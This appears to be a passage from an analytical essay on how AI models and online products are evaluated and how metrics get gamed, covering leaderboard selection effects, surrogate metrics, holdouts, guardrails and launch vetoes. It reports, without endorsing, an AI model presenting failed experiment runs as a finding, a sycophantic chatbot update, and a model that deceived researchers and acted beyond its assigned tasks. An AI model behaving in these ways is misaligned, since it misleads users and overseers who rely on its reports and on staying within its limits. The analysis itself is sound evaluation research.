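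Companies can also train on the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited, which suggests the model had learned to suit this kind of test. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model to judge the answers, so the result doesn't show how many more votes people would have cast for the model. ArenaHard and Arena scores correlate strongly across existing models, but the correlation could weaken for a model trained on Arena data.

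Selection can distort rankings on fixed benchmarks as well. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even before correcting for private testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. A company that rewarded a team for climbing one place would therefore usually be rewarding noise, though models further apart in the ranking may still differ reliably.

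Yang and Chen also find that private testing inflates benchmark scores less when a company tests similar versions of a model, because similar models tend to fail the same questions. In their illustrations, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tried or how similar they were, so they can't calculate the right correction.

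### Grading models on real work

Epoch AI has tried to make its tests more like what people use models for by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would receive, and one attempt at each task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

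In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models by the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that they met. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The researchers still count this as failure, because they would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A simple automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could have missed this error.

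In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch published in November, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

An index can hide such differences because strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. In an earlier example from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Rewarding researchers for the overall score would give them a reason to work on whichever area was easiest to improve.

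The 17-point difference may be partly luck. If the gap between the two models varied by about 30 points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points (30/√11), and a difference of 17 points would fall just short of statistical significance.

Another test based on real work put the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. Both results could be right, since a model may suit one employer's work better than another's. A company therefore has to decide whose work to test before it can say which model is better.

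Hand grading is also slow, and using models instead would risk biased grades, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Both tests are new and labs have had little time to train for them, so it is too early to know how well they would still measure model quality if they became targets.

### Comparing the measures

Expert raters can catch faults that users overlook, but they don't always agree. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software engineers found more broken tasks than the agent-assisted review did, and the two reviews often differed on why a task was broken.

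A written behaviour standard describes how a company wants its model to behave, even where users would reward something else. OpenAI's standard is called the Model Spec. After the sycophantic update to ChatGPT, OpenAI concluded that strong evaluations have to support its stated goals. Raters can use a standard to decide what to look for, but somebody still has to test the model against it.

| Measure | What it can show | What it tends to miss | Cost | How a team can inflate it |
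|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Whether a model solves well-defined tasks | Open-ended work, and whether users need the tasks | Cheap to run, expensive to build and check | Train on leaked or similar questions; report the best of many versions |
| Expert raters | Mistakes and poor judgement that users overlook | What ordinary users need, and faults raters don't look for | High for every round | Adapt to the raters' tastes |
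| Written behaviour standard | Whether a model behaves as the company intends | Situations the writers did not foresee | Writing it, plus tests or raters to apply it | Follow the wording but not the intention; loosen the wording |
| Side-by-side votes | Which answers people prefer on their own questions | Errors voters can't see, and effects after the conversation | Cheap per vote, but many voters needed | Flatter voters; pick the luckiest version |
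| Live metrics | What people do with a product in ordinary use | Why they do it, and slow or hidden harm | Cheap per user once the software exists, but users see bad versions | Prompt empty visits or clicks; run many small tests |

Replacing live metrics with offline evaluations would remove the direct reward for empty visits, but teams could still be rewarded for luck if they tried many versions and reported the best score. It would also create a new gap between what the test measures and what the product is for, and SWE-bench Verified shows that this gap can widen as models improve.

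### When disagreement is informative

Direct measures of model quality and product metrics fail for different reasons, so a conflict between them can reveal a fault that would be missed with only one. The conflict has to be larger than the noise in both. If a model gains one place on a leaderboard and the return rate stays the same, chance could easily explain both results.

A model can clearly improve offline without changing live metrics, and this mismatch is often harmless. Users may already have had what they needed, few of them may have seen a difference, or the test may have been too small. The Booking.com results suggest that such cases are common, so any one of them is weak evidence of a problem with the model.

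A rise in live metrics alongside worse offline scores or doubts among testers is more worrying, because engagement can rise when a product gets worse. Suppose 10% of the changes that raise a chatbot's return rate make it worse for its users, and testers object to 60% of these harmful changes and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 such changes, they object to 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 90 of the 900 others. A change that testers object to therefore has a 40% chance of being harmful (60/150), compared with 10% for all the changes. Most of the objections are mistaken, but each is a good reason to investigate before launch. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the sycophantic update.

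The calculation depends on the testers noticing harm that the metric misses. If they enjoy flattery as much as users do, they will object no more often to a flattering model than to a frank one, and their approval will add no information. Agreement between thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side votes is also not very reassuring, because a pleasant tone can raise both.

Disagreement between measures also doesn't show which one is wrong. When a search engine displays the time in Rome at the top of the page, raters may approve while clicks fall, and the click metric is wrong. When a programming model writes a correct fix that users keep but a benchmark rejects, the benchmark is wrong. To find out, somebody has to examine the cases where the measures conflict, such as the chatbot answers that users liked and expert raters did not.

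## Which design choices narrow the gap, and how well do they work?

Shrinkage and sample splitting bring a team's credit closer to its true gain on the metric. To address the gap between the metric and the product's purpose, a company can look for a better metric, or keep an imperfect one and change how it decides on launches and rewards. Much of the evidence on better metrics comes from companies trying to predict retention or another business outcome, so it shows how well a short-term metric predicts a long-term one, but not whether the long-term one reflects what users gain.

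### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with hundreds of past A/B tests can check which quick metrics moved in the same direction as its long-term metric. A simple correlation between the estimated effects on the two metrics across tests can mislead, because both estimates come from the same users. If chance puts a few extra keen users in the treatment group, clicks and retention will both be higher there. The estimated effects would therefore be correlated even if both groups in every test got the same version.

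Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a way to remove this shared noise at Google and tried it on 307 tests of a recommender system. They illustrate the problem with invented data. The true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.2, the noise in the two estimates has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation between the estimates is then

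(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53,

which makes the proxy look far better than it is. In the real tests, the noise in many quick metrics had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term one.

The company can work out the noise in each test from the variation between users, so a statistical model can separate it from the true effects. Tripuraneni and colleagues then rate each proxy by

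quality = ρ / √(1 + N/T),

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric, N is the variance of the noise in the proxy's estimate, and T is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. A good proxy has to follow the long-term metric and also be precise enough in a test of the planned size.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose new subscriptions have ρ = 0.8 but a noise ratio N/T of 8 in a small test, while clicks have ρ = 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5. Clicks are the better proxy, at 0.41 against 0.27. With 20 times as many users, both noise ratios fall by a factor of 20 and subscriptions are better, at 0.68 against 0.49. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) develops this idea by combining the proxy with the long-term metric itself.

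Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three quick metrics into a weighted score. On tests they had kept out of the fitting, the score had a quality of 0.30, modestly better than the best single metric (0.26) and a combination built by an older method (0.28). The method assumes that new tests resemble past ones.

Netflix used related methods to change how it makes launch decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared launch rules on 123 past tests, using sample splitting to avoid the winner's curse. A rule based on a new proxy would have produced about 33% more long-term gain than the existing rule. The p-value was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Netflix adopted the rule and had computed the new metric for 257 tests by February 2025. The paper doesn't report whether the extra gains appeared in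 those later tests.

Removing shared noise can also make proxies harder to rank. Provenzano gives an example with two proxies whose true effects have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the long-term metric. Shared noise adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so the company observes 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values on average but narrows the difference from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having a limited number of tests stays the same. The company would need 16 times as many tests to rank the two proxies as reliably as before.

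In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ranked pairs of proxies correctly 82% of the time, and the most aggressive correction only 64%. The uncorrected method worked because of the link Provenzano had found between customer-level association and true effects. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, below all but one of the corrections. A company that suspects a clickbait pattern therefore has more reason to correct than Zalando did, and it can check for one with the same split-half comparison.

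All these methods treat the long-term metric as the goal. If that metric is retention and flattery makes people stay, a better proxy for retention will reward flattery more reliably.

### Predicting long-term effects

A surrogate index is a prediction of each user's long-term outcome from their early behaviour. The company compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups to estimate the long-term effect. This works only if the change affects the outcome entirely through the early behaviour used in the prediction, and if the prediction model has captured how that behaviour affects the outcome. The first condition would fail if, for example, a new cancellation page changed how many people renew without changing anything they do in their first two weeks.

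Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method against real long-term results at Netflix. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of personalisation algorithms with controls. The researchers used each user's first 14 days to predict the average of the same metric over 63 days:

prediction = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄,

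where Y₁ is the metric on day 1 and the weights β come from earlier data on the same users or from a similar test. The index and the full 63 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% would also have qualified on the 63-day data. The index found 65% of the versions that qualified on the 63-day data, and it never favoured one that those data showed to be significantly harmful.

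The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed that often. The index showed no significant effect for 86.5% of versions, so it must have disagreed with the 63-day results on at least 7.5% of them, and the true agreement was probably a little below 95%. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, which builds in some agreement.

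Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the missed winners. A company that finds 65% of them needs about 54% more tests to find the same number (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), but each test takes less than a quarter as long. This assumes that extra tests require few resources and that teams don't run out of good ideas. If the company also credits teams with raw estimates, more tests give them more chances to get credit for noise.

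Simple versions may be enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said the short-term effect on a long-term metric is often hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-term effect, and most distrusted complicated indices that nobody could explain. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) makes a case for more complex models when a company has many noisy measures. A regression that uses all the measures and limits their weights then does better than choosing the measures most correlated with the outcome.

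When a company rewards teams for raising a surrogate metric, the greatest danger is that a team may raise it in a new way. One workshop participant described a class of past tests in which activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it might no longer predict day-60 activity, because the original link existed when people chose to return without reminders. Participants also warned that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading when used to evaluate a change to ranking.

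A company may not notice when early signals miss part of a change's effect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) examined an email campaign to 64,000 customers. Early signals such as website visits could predict purchases, but they missed some of the ways the campaign affected them. The index based on these signals was wrong by 24.9%, and its 95% margins of error contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check detected the problem in only 11% of random splits of the data, though it did detect a similar fault in a dataset of 14 million people.

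Chen recommends using the long-term outcomes that have already arrived to correct the predictions. People usually join an experiment over several weeks, so some of the earliest users have finished the waiting period by the time the company has to decide. The corrected estimate is

effect among early users + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among early users),

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the early users are typical, the part in brackets averages zero even when the predictions are wrong, so it can make the estimate more precise without biasing it. The method fails if the effect of the change drifts over the enrolment period. It also needs enough early outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 people with rare purchases, its 95% margins of error were right only 85% of the time.

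### Surveys, quality ratings and user controls

A product can also use signals that indicate value more directly than clicks do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on these signals from public sources and from the 2024 workshop of platform experts mentioned earlier. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual items, for example by asking whether a post was worth their time.

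The predictions that fill in for missing answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain only 4% of the variation. They can still help with ranking. If a platform picks the post with the highest predicted rating out of 100, its actual rating will be about 0.5 standard deviations above average (0.2 × 2.5), compared with 2.5 if the predictions were perfect.

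The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also rate almost everything four or five out of five, so YouTube once used a scale on which four of the five options ranged from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. This can be a sensible way to develop a survey, but a team rewarded for survey scores could do the same to find a question that gives its product high scores. Somebody outside the team should therefore settle the wording before the test.

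User controls, such as a button to hide a post, also produce little data, because typically only a few per cent of users use them. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike and ranked posts accordingly, people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Some users report or hide posts to suppress their opponents, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

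Surveys about satisfaction with the whole product come closer to measuring what the product is for, but they rarely detect the effect of one change. By the usual formula, a test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations needs about 15.7/d² answers in each group, so an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take 157,000 answers per group. Cunningham and colleagues report that only the largest platforms are likely to produce detectable changes in such measures.

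These signals address the gap between metric and purpose, but they can widen the gap between estimated and true gains. A launch metric based on a few survey answers is noisier than one based on clicks, so the winner's curse is stronger unless the company corrects the team's credit for it.

### Long-running holdouts

A company can keep a small group of users, called a holdout, on an old version for months after everyone else has moved on. Some holdouts test a single change. Others withhold everything a team has launched over 6–12 months, so the company can judge the team by the total difference between the two groups.

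The second kind directly addresses inflated credit. Suppose a chatbot company with 10 million users keeps 100,000 of them on last year's version. Its teams claim to have raised the return rate by a total of 6 points, but the rate is only 2.5 points higher among other users than in this holdout group. With a return rate of about 40%, the standard error of that difference is 0.15 points, so the true total is almost certainly far below 6. The comparison doesn't show which teams claimed too much. That would require a separate holdout for each team, and ten holdouts of that size would deny a million people some of the improvements.

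Holdouts also show effects that a short test misses. Participants at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, 15% of the final effect appears within one week, 28% within two weeks, and 88% within three months.

Most participants thought that short- and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. However, they made an exception for changes to the quality of content, which matter most here:

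- Facebook stopped sending notifications that users were unlikely to find relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.
- Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.
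- Bing deliberately made search results worse in an experiment. People at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

A team rewarded on two-week results would have had a reason to reject the first change and launch the other two. Companies may publish such reversals because they are interesting, and Sigerson and colleagues say systematic evidence is scarce.

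Long tests require engineers to maintain the old version, and some users miss a better product. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, so the tests that run long are a poor sample of all changes. Engineers also keep updating the new version during many long tests, which makes it unclear which update caused the final result. Companies therefore use holdouts mainly to check their quicker surrogate metrics, which the workshop participants agreed can't be validated without at least a few holdouts.

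### A guardrail on satisfaction

When no single metric is good enough, a company can add conditions for a launch. One simple condition is that a guardrail metric must not show a statistically significant drop. But a harmful change may pass just because the test was too small to detect the harm.

A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines such tests in its launch recommendations. If δ is the true effect and m is the margin, the success metric needs evidence that δ > 0, and each guardrail needs evidence that δ > −m.

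Suppose a streaming service tests a new home page. Time spent rises by 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.5%, which is a clear gain. The company also surveys 5,000 people in each group. Satisfaction is 70.0% in the control group and 69.2% in the treatment group, a fall of 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.92. Before the test, the company decided to accept a fall in satisfaction of at most 1 point.

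A test for a significant fall would let the launch go ahead, since 0.8 points is less than one standard error. For a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, the company calculates how low the true effect could plausibly be:

−0.8 − 1.645 × 0.92 ≈ −2.3 points.

This is below −1, so the launch fails the guardrail. The new page may well be harmless, but the company doesn't yet have enough evidence to show it.

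To have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the test would need about 26,000 answers per group. If 5% of users respond to the survey, that means including 520,000 people in each group. If the larger test also showed a fall of 0.8 points, the lower limit would be about −1.5 and the launch would fail again, but this time the fall would be statistically significant. Spotify's rule would catch this too, because it also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration.

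Adding guardrails doesn't make a harmful change more likely to pass. A change that breaches one margin still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test by luck, however many others it passes. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the significance level needs no correction, but the tests need more users. With five independent guardrails and an 80% chance of passing each, a harmless change would pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 96% keeps the total risk of a wrong rejection below 20%, but requires almost twice as many users.

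Small losses can still add up. With 26,000 answers per group, a change that truly lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points passes the guardrail about 54% of the time. If teams test 20 such changes that also raise time spent, about 11 will launch and satisfaction will fall by more than 3 points, even though no single change exceeded the margin. Teams may also start treating the margin as an allowance. Manheim describes a similar effect in aviation, where airlines used a legal limit on crews' working hours as a target. A company can reduce this risk by setting a yearly limit on the total loss for each guardrail and measuring that loss with a holdout.

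Guardrails also cover only harms that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch criteria in April 2025, so the update would have passed even a strict rule. Guardrails don't correct inflated credit for the success metric either.

### Combining objectives with explicit weights

A company can also combine its objectives in one score instead of setting limits. Suppose the streaming service counts each percentage point of satisfaction as worth w per cent of time spent. The new home page then scores 2.0 − 0.8w, so it wins with 0.4 if w is 2 but loses with −0.4 if w is 3. The weight makes the trade-off public, so managers have to argue about what satisfaction is worth before they know which team will benefit.

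Under a weighted score, a large enough gain in time spent can always offset a loss of satisfaction, which a guardrail would prevent. The score also includes the noise from its least precise component. With 5,000 survey answers per group and a weight of 3 on satisfaction, the standard error of the score is 2.8, compared with 0.5 for time spent alone. The score may be closer to the product's purpose, but a team paid for raw gains in it could earn much more through luck than a team paid for gains in time spent.

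Nobody has a reliable way to choose the weights. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus even on how to set them to maximise retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, and comparisons between users are biased because active users differ from others in many ways. Schultzberg and colleagues add that a large company's products may be too different to share one score. They also say that a complicated formula makes it harder for teams to understand their results.

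Platforms can also vary the weights by subject. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, where engagement and quality were especially likely to conflict. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop said they used different ranking rules for political and health content.

### Vetoes and independent evaluators

An expert can object to a fault that no metric covers. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes that raised a chatbot's return rate, letting any tester's objection block a launch would prevent 60 harmful launches and 90 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful launch does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. For a typical change to a recommender, investigating each objection may be better than an automatic veto. The case for a veto is much stronger when a launch could do severe or irreversible harm.

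On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

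This differs from April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts. It is good evidence that a quality bar can stop a commercially important model. However, the reports don't mention any A/B tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it isn't clear that OpenAI gave up a measured gain in usage. The faults were also more serious than excessive praise. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new model to sell. A veto would be harder to uphold if the fault were mild, the live metrics were excellent and a competitor had just pulled ahead.

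Commercial pressure can weaken a veto without anyone removing it. Managers may keep asking for tests until one gives a favourable result, appoint reviewers who rarely object, or let reviewers' proposals lapse, as happened with Facebook's task force on polarisation. Objections would be harder to ignore if the standard were written down and people outside the product team could see the results.

Using evaluators who gain nothing from a launch also helps. Google pays raters to judge search results by written guidelines, and their pay doesn't depend on whether an engineer's change succeeds. Manheim suggests letting people not directly involved choose some of the measures or weights after the work is finished, so that teams can't aim at them. But teams then get slower feedback and may find the outcome unfair. Independent evaluators also know less about the product, and they stop being independent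 if their own managers have to meet the same growth goal.

An evaluator outside the team can help with both gaps by insisting on an estimate from a holdout and reading the new model's answers. The evidence is mostly indirect, since these companies have not published comparisons of launches judged by insiders and outsiders.

### Weaker rewards and new metrics

A company can also reduce the reward for improving the metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that rewards for easily measured work should be weaker when that work displaces other valuable work. Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for every further gain. For example, salespeople who get a bonus for meeting a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those paid for every sale.

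In the earlier example with 100 possible changes, suppose a change earns full credit once its true effect on the metric reaches 1, and the team launches a random qualifying change instead of the best one.

| Relation between value and empty engagement | Value if the team launches the top scorer | Value if it launches any change above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal variance | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Strongly opposed | −0.9 | −0.5 |

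The lower pressure halves the harm where the metric is misleading, but also halves the benefit where it is useful. A threshold is therefore most useful when a company has reason to distrust the metric's highest scores, for example because its errors are heavy-tailed. Teams may also stop trying once they reach the threshold, and they can reach it by luck if the company applies it to raw estimates.

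Metrics become less useful as people learn to raise them, so Manheim recommends reviewing them on a schedule and, in some cases, keeping them secret or changing them. Schools similarly write a new exam each year, but pupils still learn what kinds of question to expect. Product teams can work out a secret metric from which launches earn praise, and managers judged by the same results may reveal it. If metrics change too often, the company can no longer compare one year's work with the next, and teams may abandon slow projects that might not be rewarded under the next metric.

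A review is more useful if it tests whether the metric still works. Sigerson and colleagues note that even a few long experiments can test how well a surrogate predicts long-term effects, although learning a new surrogate takes at least as many experiments as it has components. A company could run several long tests each year on changes that raised its main metric. If those gains increasingly fail to last, or if users' ratings fall as the metric rises, the company has a reason to replace the metric before setting the next round of goals.
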